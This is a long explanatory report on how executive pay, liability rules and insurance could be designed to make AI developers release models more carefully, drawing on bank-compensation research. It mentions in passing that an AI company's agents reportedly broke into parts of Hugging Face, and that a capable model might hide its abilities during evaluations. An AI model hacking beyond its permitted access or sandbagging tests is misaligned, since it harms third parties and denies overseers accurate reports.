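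Commercial insurers could not meet such a requirement today. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Anthropic takes in that much revenue about every seven hours. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it doesn't exist. Anthropic warned investors that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

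Many insurers are limiting their coverage of AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in ordinary business liability policies across 49 states. Some AI-specific policies exclude "black-box" systems that the buyer can't explain, which would rule out most modern models. Insurers mainly fear many claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not thousands of claims from a single provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

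Even a small policy can be useful to outsiders, because before insurers agree to cover a model they often run simulations to estimate how often it will fail, which Hindustan Times describes as a de facto audit. But a developer with $131 billion can do without a $50 million policy, so an insurer that asked it to change its bonuses would probably lose the customer.

### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman proposes shared residual liability: if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest. A formula based on things like computing power and AI revenue would set each company's share. Friedman models the idea on state funds that make insurers pay a failed competitor's claims, and hopes that developers would watch one another more closely than a regulator could.

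If the invented firm had ten rivals, each also worth 150, and caused 1,000 of harm, it would pay 150 and each rival would pay 85. That would give the rivals a strong reason to watch it. With only five rivals, which is closer to the real number of leading developers, all six firms would go bankrupt and the victims would still be owed 100.

The firm that rushes still loses at most 150, so its owner's limit stays at 27%. The plan would change her behaviour only if her rivals could put pressure on her. The formula would also do little to reward caution, because computing power and revenue measure a developer's size, not how carefully it tests its models.

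Nuclear operators have had a similar arrangement since 1975. After a large accident at any operator's plant, all the others must help pay for it. They still did not police one another effectively until after Three Mile Island. Trout takes this as a sign that companies respond more to premiums they pay in advance.

The rivals might demand changes to executives' pay, such as a ban on bonuses for release dates. Competitors who agree on what to pay people risk breaking antitrust law, so the rivals would need an exemption. Friedman suggests an exemption for safety agreements in general. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opposes any antitrust exemption for AI companies and would rather make each one pay for the damage it does.

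### Senator Hawley's liability plan

One of the two bills Hawley has co-sponsored is the AI LEAD Act, which he introduced in 2025 with the Democrat Dick Durbin. It would class AI systems as products, so people harmed by them could sue much as they would over a faulty appliance (Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October 2026. The bill covers hacking by AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to build reasonable safeguards into an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The attorney general and state attorneys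 general could also sue to stop these developers.

The bill would fill a gap. OpenAI has admitted that its agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The law firm Dickinson Wright's article *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that hacking laws generally require someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. The bill's words "had reason to know" would also make it harder for executives to protect themselves by not asking.

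Neither bill appears to regulate pay. They would affect executives through the share price, and only to the extent that developers can't pass the cost of liability on to others. One large provider's new terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright. But a non-customer whose computers an AI agent broke into would not have signed those terms and could still sue the developer.

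### Who pays when someone sues an executive?

Murphy said the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time". Insurance cannot cover a prison sentence, so executives would find this threat, like the criminal penalties in the Sanders and Casar bill, unusually hard to pass on. But prosecutors would have to show what a particular executive did or failed to do, which may be difficult in a company with thousands of staff.

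Executives can usually pass damages on to their company or its insurer. Most large companies indemnify their executives, which means they promise to pay legal costs and any damages that result from the job, as long as the executive acted in good faith. Companies also buy directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when the company is bankrupt or legally barred from paying. In Delaware, for example, a company generally can't reimburse an executive for damages she owes the company itself after a shareholder suit, but an insurer can. Florida's attorney general has sued both OpenAI and Altman personally, but OpenAI or its insurers might well cover any damages he owed.

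Executives may lose part of this protection. Insurers have asked regulators to approve AI exclusions for directors' and officers' policies, and some of these exclusions bar any claim that results from using AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that such exclusions will spread. At an AI developer, almost every claim would involve AI. Executives at a rich company would be little affected, because its indemnity would still protect them. The exclusions would matter after a disaster that bankrupted the company and left the indemnity worth little. Victims could then pursue money that executives had already made by selling shares, which a fall in the share price would not reduce.

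David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's AI task force, wrote that if staff reported a safety problem internally under September's voluntary accord, an insurer could also use the report to deny executives cover in some circumstances (Hindustan Times). Executives would then risk more by ignoring a warning, but they would also have a reason to discourage staff from writing one down.

Lawmakers could directly limit how much companies and insurers protect executives from liability. US regulators already forbid banks to pay the civil fines that regulators impose on their executives, or to buy insurance that would. Applying this rule to AI developers would first require fines on individuals, since California's SB 53 fines only the company. In Germany, a company that insures its top managers must leave each of them to pay at least 10% of any damage, up to a cap of no less than one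 and a half times their fixed annual salary. At Dario Amodei's salary, the lowest permitted cap would be about $2.1 million, which is tiny compared with the value of his shares but would be significant for many hired managers. German managers can buy their own insurance for that share, however, so lawmakers copying the rule would need to ban that too.

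## What terms could outsiders ask for in a pay plan?

Damages, fines and insurance premiums affect executives mostly through the share price. A pay plan can add rewards and losses that the share price doesn't reflect, but outsiders have to ask for something more specific than "link pay to safety". Whoever drafts the clause must decide what the executive gains or loses, when, and who judges it, then work out how an executive could get round it.

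The invented release shows roughly how large the gains or losses in a pay plan need to be. Suppose its values are in billions of dollars and an executive owns 1% of the firm. After a careful release, her shares are worth $1.10 billion. After a rushed one, they have a 90% chance of being worth $1.50 billion and a 10% chance of being worth nothing, which averages $1.35 billion. She expects to gain $250 million by rushing, so a pay plan must make rushing cost her at least that much.

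### A bonus for safety

The simplest design is an annual cash bonus based on the independent directors' year-end scores of each executive's safety work. The best existing example is Microsoft's cybersecurity bonus, which followed outside pressure. In April 2024 a US government review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a 2023 break-in to its email service and had given security too little priority, according to VietnamPlus' *Dấu ấn điều hành của CEO Satya Nadella tại Microsoft*. The next month Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on security.

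For the year to June 2025, security counted for 10% of chief executive Satya Nadella's cash bonus, according to Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025). His target bonus was three times his $2.5 million salary, so the security part was $750,000 at target and $1.5 million at the maximum score of 200%. The directors scored him at 140%, so he received about $1.05 million for security. Windows Central put his total pay at $96.5 million, about 90 times the security payment.

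The table shows what each measure was worth to Nadella if he hit every target. The share figures assume the weights stay the same for all three years of his award.

| Measure | Form of pay | Value at target |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in revenue from Azure and other cloud services | Shares | $17.5 million |
| Growth in other Microsoft Cloud revenue | Shares | $17.5 million |
| Growth in consumer services revenue | Shares | $7.5 million |
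| Growth in Xbox revenue | Shares | $7.5 million |
| Company revenue and operating income | Cash | $5.25 million |
| Products, customers and stakeholders | Cash | $0.75 million |
| Culture | Cash | $0.75 million |
| Security | Cash | $0.75 million |

Most of Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella's pay plan rewarded revenue growth, and Xbox games counted for ten times as much as security. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout thinks managers at leading AI developers probably put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety.

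The directors' published reasons for the security score mostly describe effort. They credited Nadella with devoting the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to a security programme and with helping more than 700 rural hospitals. They mentioned measurable progress on all six parts of the programme but gave no figures. They also took account of Nadella's own assessment of his performance. From these reasons, an outsider can't tell what would have earned him 60%. AI safety had no separate weight, though the directors mentioned his promotion of responsible AI in explaining his culture score.

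Microsoft's shareholders seem content with its executives' pay, which 91.94% of votes supported in December 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella's pay for the following year fell about 6% to $90.6 million, partly because weak Xbox revenue pulled down his cash bonus, and that shareholders vote on it on December 8. But Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?* gives the bonus as $10.3 million, up from $9.56 million, so the fall in his total pay must have come from his shares.

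To change the 1% executive's decision, a safety bonus would have to be worth at least 0.25 if she lost it every time she rushed. If the directors noticed her rushing only half the time, it would have to be worth 0.50, or 45% of the value of her shares after a careful release. Microsoft's security bonus is far too small to change her decision, but it may still do some good, because directors who must score security every year have to ask about it.

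### How much would she have to lose?

A board can also cancel an executive's shares, but doing so after a disaster that wipes out the firm adds no deterrent, because the shares are already worthless. As with a pay rule set by law, the penalty has to apply to something earlier, such as skipping a required test.

Suppose rushing means skipping the test and an outside evaluator catches her half the time, whether or not a disaster follows. If caught, she forfeits a fraction *f* of her stake. She does better by taking care when:

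1.35 × (1 − 0.5*f*) < 1.10

1 − 0.5*f* < 0.815

*f* > 0.37

Forfeiting about 37% of her stake is therefore enough if she believes the chance of disaster is 10%. If she were more optimistic, she would expect more from rushing, so the penalty would have to be larger. The table gives the smallest forfeiture that would persuade her. Its middle column uses a 3.5% chance of disaster, at which the public would be indifferent between the two releases.

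| Chance that the evaluator catches her | She thinks disaster is 10% likely | 3.5% likely | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19% | 24% | 27% |
| 75% | 25% | 32% | 36% |
| 50% | 37% | 48% | 53% |
| 25% | 74% | 96% | no forfeiture is enough |

Better detection works as well as a bigger penalty, and directors are probably more willing to check often than to take away half of a colleague's wealth. False alarms weaken the clause because taking care no longer fully protects an executive. If the evaluator also wrongly accused a careful executive one time in ten, the forfeiture would have to rise from 37% to 44%.

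These percentages apply to everything she owns in the company. Under the common four-year schedule, an executive with a single award has less than 37% of it left to vest after about two and a half years. From then on, a board that could cancel only unvested shares could not take enough. With founders, this is true from the start, because their new awards are tiny compared with their old shares.

### A safety condition on vesting

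Under Microsoft's plan, an executive who scores badly on safety can make up the lost pay by doing well on cloud revenue. A safety gate prevents this because no shares vest until the executive meets a safety condition.

Private companies already put conditions on vesting for other purposes, as Anthropic did when it made its executives' RSUs depend on the listing. A board could withhold each instalment until an outside evaluator confirms that the company finished every required test on each model it released that quarter. Anthropic's trustees could appoint the evaluator, and the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could check this itself.

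The gate's weakness is that it puts pressure on the evaluator. If one missed test could cost Dario and Daniela Amodei awards worth about $335 million each, an evaluator would hesitate to fail them over anything less than a scandal. If the gate also covered ordinary staff, thousands of people would want a pass. Smaller stakes would reduce this pressure but also weaken the incentive. A quarterly instalment of a four-year award is about 6% of it, far below the 37% in the example.

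The board could instead make the loss grow with the seriousness of the failure, up to the whole unvested award, and apply the gate only to people who decide on releases. It should also cancel the instalment rather than postpone it, because an executive who expects the share price to rise loses little by receiving the same shares a year late.

Executives could still get around a gate by keeping the list of required tests short, so the evaluator needs a say in the list before the year begins.

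### Deferral, malus and clawback

Deferring part of a share award lets the board withhold those shares if problems emerge. It also stops the executive from selling them before a disaster becomes known and the price falls. Britain's rules for bankers are the most developed model of deferral.

Malus is much easier to use than clawback, because the company still holds the shares, while an executive who has already been paid may have spent the money, paid tax on it or hired a lawyer to contest the recovery. In September 2016 US regulators fined the bank Wells Fargo because its staff had opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Within three weeks its directors had cancelled $41 million of unvested shares belonging to the chief executive, John Stumpf. They didn't announce until the following April that they would also recover about $28 million that the bank had already paid him.

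The directors who judge the case usually appointed the executive and often share some blame for what went wrong, so they may prefer a quiet departure with a generous settlement. The clause should therefore freeze her awards as soon as an investigation starts and bar any settlement until it ends.

The plan's definition of misconduct also matters. Microsoft's policy is broader than Anthropic's because it allows the company to recover executives' pay after misconduct as well as after an accounting correction. But a chief executive who approves a shorter test because a rival is about to launch may not have broken any rule. Unless the plan defines shortening the test as misconduct, she can argue that she made an ordinary business decision.

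### Debt-like pay

A company can promise an executive a fixed sum in, say, ten years, which she loses if the company goes bankrupt first. The sum doesn't grow if the company does well. Nobody has to judge her conduct to decide whether she gets the money, because a bankruptcy is easy to recognise.

The sum has to be very large to offset her shares. With a 10% chance of disaster, the 1% executive gains 0.25 by rushing, so she needs a fixed claim of at least 2.5, more than twice the value of her shares, before the risk of losing it outweighs the gain. To make her take care whenever the chance of disaster is above the public's 3.5%, the claim would have to be about 10, or nine times the value of her shares. A founder with $20 billion of shares would need a promise of about $45 billion even at a 10% chance of disaster. This design suits hired executives with modest holdings better than founders.

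Pay that executives lose only in bankruptcy also does nothing about disasters that the firm survives, but a company can tie the loss to an earlier event. Since 2013 the Swiss bank UBS has paid part of its senior staff's bonuses in notes that it writes off if its capital falls below a set level. William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, suggested in 2014 that banks hold back part of senior staff's pay for as long as a decade and use it to pay any large fines. All of the senior staff would lose money, whoever was at fault, so they would have a reason to watch one another.

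An AI developer could use such a pool to pay fines and court damages after an accident. Its managers would have a reason to drag out victims' lawsuits until the ten years were up, so the clause should go by the date of the accident, not the judgment. They might also persuade the board to pay out the pool early when trouble looked likely.

### Cash for the people who evaluate risk

*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a 2024 post on the online forum LessWrong, proposes paying risk evaluators in cash to avoid a conflict of interest. Nearly everyone at an AI developer, including the people who decide whether a model is safe to release, receives much of their pay in shares. Those shares would probably fall in value if the company stopped releasing models, so someone who raises the alarm may lose a lot of money.

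Suppose an evaluator at the invented firm has shares worth $3 million before the release. They would be worth $3.3 million after a careful release and an average of $4.05 million after a rushed one. Reporting that the tests are unfinished would cost her $750,000 on average. If she were paid in cash, reporting would cost her nothing directly.

One person replied that mid-level engineers at the large developers earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in shares, so paying 1,000 of them entirely in cash would cost an extra $600 million a year. Others answered that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risk, and that a successful company can raise the cash by selling shares to investors. Pay has since risen. The average OpenAI employee received $1.5 million of stock in 2025, so switching 100 evaluators to cash at that rate would cost about $150 million a year, which OpenAI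 could easily afford.

The most interesting objection in the replies is that evaluators should have as much to lose as everyone else. A warning from someone who is giving up a fortune is hard to dismiss, and colleagues may listen more readily to one of their own than to a separate safety team. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement probably drew more attention because he believed it would cost him most of his family's wealth. Someone else replied that a company's response to a risk estimate shouldn't depend on how loyal the evaluator seems or how much she sacrificed. The objector agreed but doubted that real companies work that well, and still favoured cash overall. Cash does seem better, because most people probably wouldn't give up a fortune to make a warning more convincing.

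A company could stop paying evaluators in shares, as proposed, and leave them with a conflict of interest. An evaluator may hold shares from an earlier job there, or hope to move back to a product team that pays in shares. Her manager may decide her cash bonus and want the model released. The company would also have to buy back her old shares at a fair price and let someone outside the release decision set her pay. Even then, the executive who reads her report would still own shares, so the proposal would improve the advice without changing the executive's incentives.

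One of the bolder proposals in the replies was to pay evaluators nothing until events prove them right, and then a huge prize. That would shut out anyone without savings, and evaluators short of money are easier to influence. Another was "windfall equity", which would pay only if AI safely made the world much better, but it is unclear who would decide whether it had. One reply cited the old liability rules for bankers. Until the 1930s, shareholders in most US banks could lose their investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares. If the 1% executive owed another 1.00 after a disaster, she would rush only if the chance of disaster was below 16%, compared with 27% today.

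### Limits on selling and hedging

Rules on selling shares determine how long executives remain exposed to the consequences of their choices, but not how much they earn. Microsoft requires its chief executive, Satya Nadella, to own shares worth 15 times his salary, or $37.5 million. That is less than the $50 million target value of a single year's award, so he could meet the requirement and still sell a great deal. The company also forbids executives from hedging their shares, trading derivatives on them or pledging them as loan collateral.

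A stricter rule would let anyone who decides on releases sell at most 10% of her shares each year. If a disaster took two years to surface, she could have sold only about a fifth of them by then, instead of all of them. But even a total ban on sales would only return her to the ordinary shareholder's 27%, far above the public's 3.5%.

A limit on share sales is one of the easier terms to ask for because the company can enforce it without judging anyone's conduct. Executives would look for other ways to get cash, such as borrowing against their shares, moving them into a family trust or selling in a tender offer that the rule doesn't cover. They could also resign, so the limit should continue for several years after they leave. A yearly limit lets people plan, whereas a ban that restarted with each major release would never end at a company that releases a model every few months.

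### Giving shares away

The Anthropic founders pledged a fixed percentage of their shares, which leaves a purely self-interested founder as willing to rush as before. A pledge to give away everything above a fixed amount would make such a founder less willing to rush.

If the 1% executive had to give away anything above 1.10, she would have 1.10 for certain after a careful release and an average of 0.99 after a rushed one, so she would take care however small the chance of disaster. If she could keep up to 1.30, rushing would bring her 1.17 on average, and she would rush. The cap has to be close to what her shares would be worth after a careful release, which nobody knows in advance. A cap based on Anthropic's share price at its 2025 buyback would have left its executives with a lot to lose and almost nothing to gain from anything the company did, including work that made its models safer.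 Weiss's capped owner opposed a safety feature for the same reason.

Companies also tend to drop caps when the caps start to matter. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment in 2019 and dropped its profit caps when it reorganised in 2025.

Outsiders could more realistically ask founders to make an existing pledge binding, with dates and named recipients. It would also help if independent trustees received the shares and had to sell them gradually, because the money for a founder's favourite causes would then depend less on the next release.

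### What should the plan measure?

Bonuses, gates and forfeitures all need a measure that outsiders can check before a disaster happens. A bad measure can be worse than none. An explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 people in April 2010, and Transocean, the rig's owner, later told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety. Its bonus plan measured safety by rates of injuries and other incidents, which had improved. The executives gave away the safety part of their bonuses after an outcry.

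#### Independent evaluations

A board could tie executive pay to an outside body's assessment. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) graded seven developers, and the highest overall grades were Anthropic's C+ and OpenAI's C. One of its reviewers had very low confidence that developers were detecting dangerous capabilities in time to prevent significant harm, and saw little investment in external evaluations.

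An executive whose pay depended on the company's grade would start with the categories that are easiest to improve. Anthropic received an A− for governance and accountability and for sharing information, but a D for existential safety, which covers preparation for the most extreme risks. A company could raise its average by publishing more documents without making any model safer.

Paying executives for good test results is riskier still, because developers could choose lenient evaluators or train a model on similar questions, and a capable model might hide what it can do. It would be better to pay executives if evaluators whom the company didn't choose had a fixed number of weeks with the finished model before release and published their findings uncut. Executives would lose nothing if the evaluators found a problem.

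#### Missed commitments

Boards could cut pay when a company breaks its own published safety commitments, but most of these commitments are too vague for that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Companies often promised only that they "may consider" a step as important as pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say.

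Some companies had also weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation. Several measured risk relative to competitors, so every company could loosen its standards together without any of them breaking their commitments. A pay clause could prevent some of this by applying the commitments in force at the start of the year and requiring the outside evaluator's consent to any change that weakened them.

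A company would also need someone independent to tell the compensation committee about a broken promise. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the 12 companies zero on involving internal auditors. Outsiders might instead learn of a broken promise from the press. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported complaints from OpenAI staff that the company had rushed safety tests of a new model to meet a launch date. A single documented broken promise is a better trigger than a low score, but only if the promise was specific enough for people to tell whether the company broke it.

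#### Security incidents

A company can lower its count of security incidents by looking less hard for them. A developer that installs better monitoring will find more break-ins, and if pay depended on the count, its executives would lose money for having improved security. Attackers also choose their targets, so a high count in one year may be bad luck.

Microsoft's directors partly avoided this problem by scoring work instead of incidents, but their measure was vague. A more exact measure would be how quickly the company fixes serious flaws and tells the people affected. Executives could still label a serious flaw as minor to gain time, so the evaluator should check a sample of the labels.

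#### Near misses

A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but didn't, such as a safeguard that stopped working for a day without anyone exploiting it. Near misses are more common than disasters, so a company can learn more from them, but only if staff report them. Managers would learn to handle problems without reporting them if each report reduced the chief executive's pay, and a bonus for each report would bring in many trivial ones.

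In the United States, pilots who report an unintentional mistake to a confidential NASA system within ten days usually escape a penalty for it. An AI developer could protect reporting in the same way by leaving the number of near misses out of its pay plan and scoring executives on the percentage of reported problems that their teams fix by an agreed date. Executives should lose shares if they hide a near miss.

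### What a credible clause must state

Any of these points that the clause leaves open becomes something for the executive to bargain over after the event:

- Who it covers, by role, including people who can shorten a test or cut its budget.
- How much each person can lose, as a share of everything she holds in the company.
- Which event causes the loss, and which dated version of the safety commitments applies.
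- Who decides, who appoints and pays them, and how many days they have.
- How long the company can cancel or recover the pay, including after she leaves.
- How it treats someone who reports a problem before anyone else finds it.
- Whether she may hedge her shares, borrow against them or accept a replacement award from a new employer.
- Who can waive the clause, and how soon the company must publish the waiver and the reason for it.

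## Does changing executives' pay change how much risk firms take?

No AI developer has publicly put terms like these into the pay of the people who decide on releases, so nobody has measured whether they work there. The closest evidence comes from banks, where researchers compared what each chief executive had at stake before the financial crisis that began in 2007 with how badly the bank then did. Other researchers have studied shareholder votes, bonuses for environmental and social goals, and bonuses for low injury rates.

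### Did a large stake make bank chiefs careful?

If owning a lot of shares makes executives careful, the banks whose chief executives owned the most should have come through the financial crisis best. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) tests this on 95 mostly large US banks. It compares how much each chief executive stood to gain at the end of 2006 from a 1% rise in the bank's share price with the return to the bank's shareholders from July 2007 to December 2008.

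Banks whose chief executives had more at stake did worse. If one chief executive had about 4.7 times as much at stake as another (one standard deviation on the study's scale), the first one's bank typically returned 9.6 percentage points less. The five chief executives with the largest holdings ran Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch, Countrywide and Corus Bankshares. By the end of 2009, all five had collapsed or sold themselves to a stronger bank.

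The bank CEOs don't seem to have seen the financial crisis coming. In most quarters they sold only about 2% of their shares, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that any of them had hedged. Their average loss on shares was $31.5 million, and the median was $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the most likely explanation is that CEOs with large stakes took risks they expected to pay off for shareholders and themselves. Stock options, which many people blamed for the crisis, did not predict worse results.

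The link is less certain than the 9.6 points suggest. Each chief's stake had no reliable connection with returns when measured as a percentage of the bank instead of in dollars. Banks that were already ambitious may also have given their chiefs more shares. But even finding no link would weaken the argument that AI founders will be careful because their fortunes are at risk.

### What the bankers had already cashed out

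In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) challenged the argument that bankers' pay was not to blame because the bankers had lost money themselves. They counted the money that the top five executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman had taken out earlier. Bear Stearns sold itself in a fire sale in March 2008, and Lehman went bankrupt that September. The table leaves out salaries and uses January 2009 dollars.

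| Top five executives, 2000–2008 | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
| Share sales, net of purchases | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Holdings left after the crash | $29 million | $0 |
| Total | $1,462 million | $1,014 million |
| Value of holdings at the start of 2000 | $798 million | $601 million |
| Net gain | $664 million | $413 million |

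Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, lost $931 million compared with the peak value of his shares, but he had already received about $461 million from selling shares and $62 million in bonuses. Neither bank took back any bonuses.

Both banks had made executives wait five years before selling most of their share awards. The wait did little to restrain long-serving executives, because they could sell another five-year-old award every year. Deferral at an AI developer would likewise tie up most of a new executive's shares but let an executive in her eighth year sell a batch every year.

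Bebchuk and colleagues say their figures show an incentive to take excessive risks, but not that it drove anyone's decisions. A net gain over nine years also partly reflects nine years of work, and at the peak in early 2007 the chiefs of both banks still had more than $900 million to lose. Bebchuk and colleagues' findings conflict less with Fahlenbrach and Stulz's than they seem to, because the two studies cover different times. The chiefs had a lot at stake just before the crash, but they had been taking money out during the years when their banks moved heavily into mortgage securities.

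Bhagat and Bolton's *Financial crisis and bank executive incentive compensation* (2014) studied 14 of the largest US financial institutions and mostly agreed with Bebchuk and colleagues. The 14 CEOs sold their own bank's stock 2,048 times and bought it 73 times, according to UNH's *Big Payoffs Fueled Excessive Risk Taking by Top Executives*. Together they made a net gain of $648.9 million, even after their losses in 2008. Bhagat and Bolton still thought the crisis had several causes more important than pay.

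### Debt-like pay

Many bank CEOs are owed pensions and deferred salary, which they may lose if the bank fails. US companies had to publish fuller figures for these from the end of 2006, so researchers could compare them with how banks fared in the financial crisis that followed.

*Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis* (Bennett, Güntay and Unal, 2015) studies 371 banks, whose chief executives had on average 37 cents of debt-like pay for every dollar of shares and options. At the end of 2008, the average bank had a 3.2% chance of defaulting within a year, according to a widely used commercial model. That chance was about one percentage point lower at a bank where the ratio of debt-like pay to shares and options was one standard deviation higher. Such a bank's main banking subsidiary was also less likely to fail by 2011. Across the sample, 36 main subsidiaries failed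 by then.

*Inside Debt and Bank Risk* (van Bekkum, 2016) found that, among 319 banks, those whose executives had more debt-like pay lost less of their market value and suffered smaller extreme falls. These banks had also relied less on short-term borrowing before the crisis, so they seem to have been more cautious rather than luckier. Banks with little debt-like pay had gained more value during the boom, so shareholders might not ask for such pay.

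It is harder to say whether the pay caused the caution. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that careful people may be more willing to accept this kind of pay, and that careful banks may both offer it and hire careful people. They tried to isolate the effect of pay by using differences in chief executives' ages and in state income tax rates, and still found the link. But chief executives may become more cautious with age, whatever their pay.

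The size of the effect is also a reason to doubt that pay caused all of it. In the invented release, the executive with 1% of the firm needed a fixed claim worth more than twice her shares before she would take care. Real bankers' debt-like pay was worth only about a third as much as their shares, yet their banks were noticeably safer. The bankers' choices were probably less tempting than the invented one, but part of the link may exist because cautious bankers were more willing to accept such pay. If so, a board might still learn something about a candidate's appetite for risk by offering her a large fixed sum in ten years instead of some of her shares.

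### What the EU's bonus cap changed

The EU's cap limited bankers' bonuses to one or two times their fixed pay. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2018), in *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation*, studied its effect on executives at 45 large banks in 14 countries between 2010 and 2016. They compared executives whose contracts broke the new limit with those whose contracts already met it.

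Banks lowered the affected executives' maximum bonuses and raised their fixed pay, which left their expected pay about the same. Few good executives left, and most of the extra departures were by chief executives of banks that were doing badly. The banks did not become less risky, and on several measures they became riskier. Koetter explains in *Study on Europe's top bankers* that fixed pay "acts like insurance" because bankers receive it whatever happens, and he wants the EU to abolish the cap. *Compensation Regulation in Banking*, the version of the study published in 2023, is more cautious, describing the evidence as only suggestive and reporting no reduction in risk.

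This is consistent with the research on debt-like pay. Salaries and debt-like pay are both fixed, but a banker keeps her salary once the bank pays it, while a pension the bank still owes her remains at risk for years. Raising executives' salaries therefore does little to make them care whether the company survives.

*Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022), by two Bank of England researchers, found that the shift into fixed pay continued after the cap's first year. It used regulators' data on pay at six large British banks from 2014 to 2019. When someone's bonus came close to the limit of twice fixed pay, their fixed pay grew about 5% more the next year than that of similar colleagues, and their total pay grew no more slowly. Only about 4% of the staff studied were that close to the limit, so most were unaffected.

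Britain removed the cap in October 2023. In 2024, total pay for top managers at British banks rose about 17% compared with EU banks, with nearly all of the increase in variable pay, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025). The banks' credit risk and risk of extreme losses did not rise significantly, but they borrowed more and their shares became more sensitive to market movements. Their shareholders gained nothing overall. There is only one year of pay data, but neither imposing the cap nor removing it seems to have had much effect on the chance of a disaster.

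### What deferral and clawback changed

Deferral has a better record than the cap. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, examined the pay code that Britain introduced for banks in 2010. In the following years, British companies' contribution to the risk of a wider financial breakdown rose, but it rose less at banks. More bank chiefs also left voluntarily. The code changed several things besides deferral, so neither the smaller rise in risk nor the departures can be attributed to deferral alone.

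In 2016 Britain lengthened the minimum deferral period for some senior bankers' bonuses from three years to five or seven, but banks partly undid the change. Sakalauskaite and Harris found that these people's total pay then rose more than their colleagues' did, perhaps to compensate them for the wait. Some banks had been deferring a larger part of bonuses than the rules required, and this extra part nearly halved for the affected staff. Promotions, or new legal responsibilities introduced that year, might explain some of the rise in pay. An outsider who wins a longer deferral period should still check whether the board has raised pay or deferred a smaller part of it.

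There is also some evidence that clawback makes companies more cautious. *Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk* (Babenko, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) found that share prices moved less at companies with clawback terms, partly because these companies invested and borrowed more conservatively. Companies that adopt clawback may already be more careful, but the result held under each of several statistical methods used to allow for this.

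The threat of clawbacks may be weaker than it looks. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Clawback provisions* (2016) reports that about 60% of the 1,500 large and medium-sized US companies in a leading index had clawback terms by 2013. It also cites Babenko's research, which shows that the terms are only as strict as the companies enforcing them. US companies corrected their accounts 6,736 times between 2004 and 2019, and about 500 of those corrections were allegedly due to misconduct. Only 15 of the corrections can be matched to a company's own attempt to recover pay. Lilian Chan and three colleagues reported in 2015 that managers at companies with new clawback terms manipulated their accounts less but turned to other ways of flattering profits, such as cutting discretionary spending.

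### What happens when shareholders win a vote on pay?

Companies where shareholders demand a say on pay may already be badly run, so simply comparing them with other companies would be misleading. *Say Pays!* (2016), by Vicente Cuñat, Mireia Giné and Maria Guadalupe, avoids this problem by looking at close votes from before US law made say-on-pay compulsory, when shareholders could propose it at individual companies. A company where the proposal won 51% of the vote should be much like one where it won 49%, so the researchers could attribute later differences between them to whether the proposal passed.

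"Say Pay! Shareholder Voice and Corporate Governance" estimated that adopting say-on-pay, a regular shareholder vote on executive pay, raised a company's market value by about 5% and improved its long-term profits. It had little effect on how much executives earned or in what form. The paper suggests that the vote worked as a regular test of confidence in the chief executive, who ran the company better as a result. These gains benefit shareholders, but they don't show that a company becomes safer for other people.

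Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal used the same method in 2017 to study proposals that directly asked companies to tie executives' pay more closely to long-term results. Where these proposals narrowly passed, companies became more valuable and more profitable, spent more on innovation and treated employees and other stakeholders better. This is the best evidence that an outside vote on how executives are paid can change what a company does. At an AI developer, though, more spending on innovation could well mean training a more powerful model sooner.

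Neither study covers companies like Meta, where a proposal that the founder opposes can't come close to passing.

### Pay for environmental and social goals

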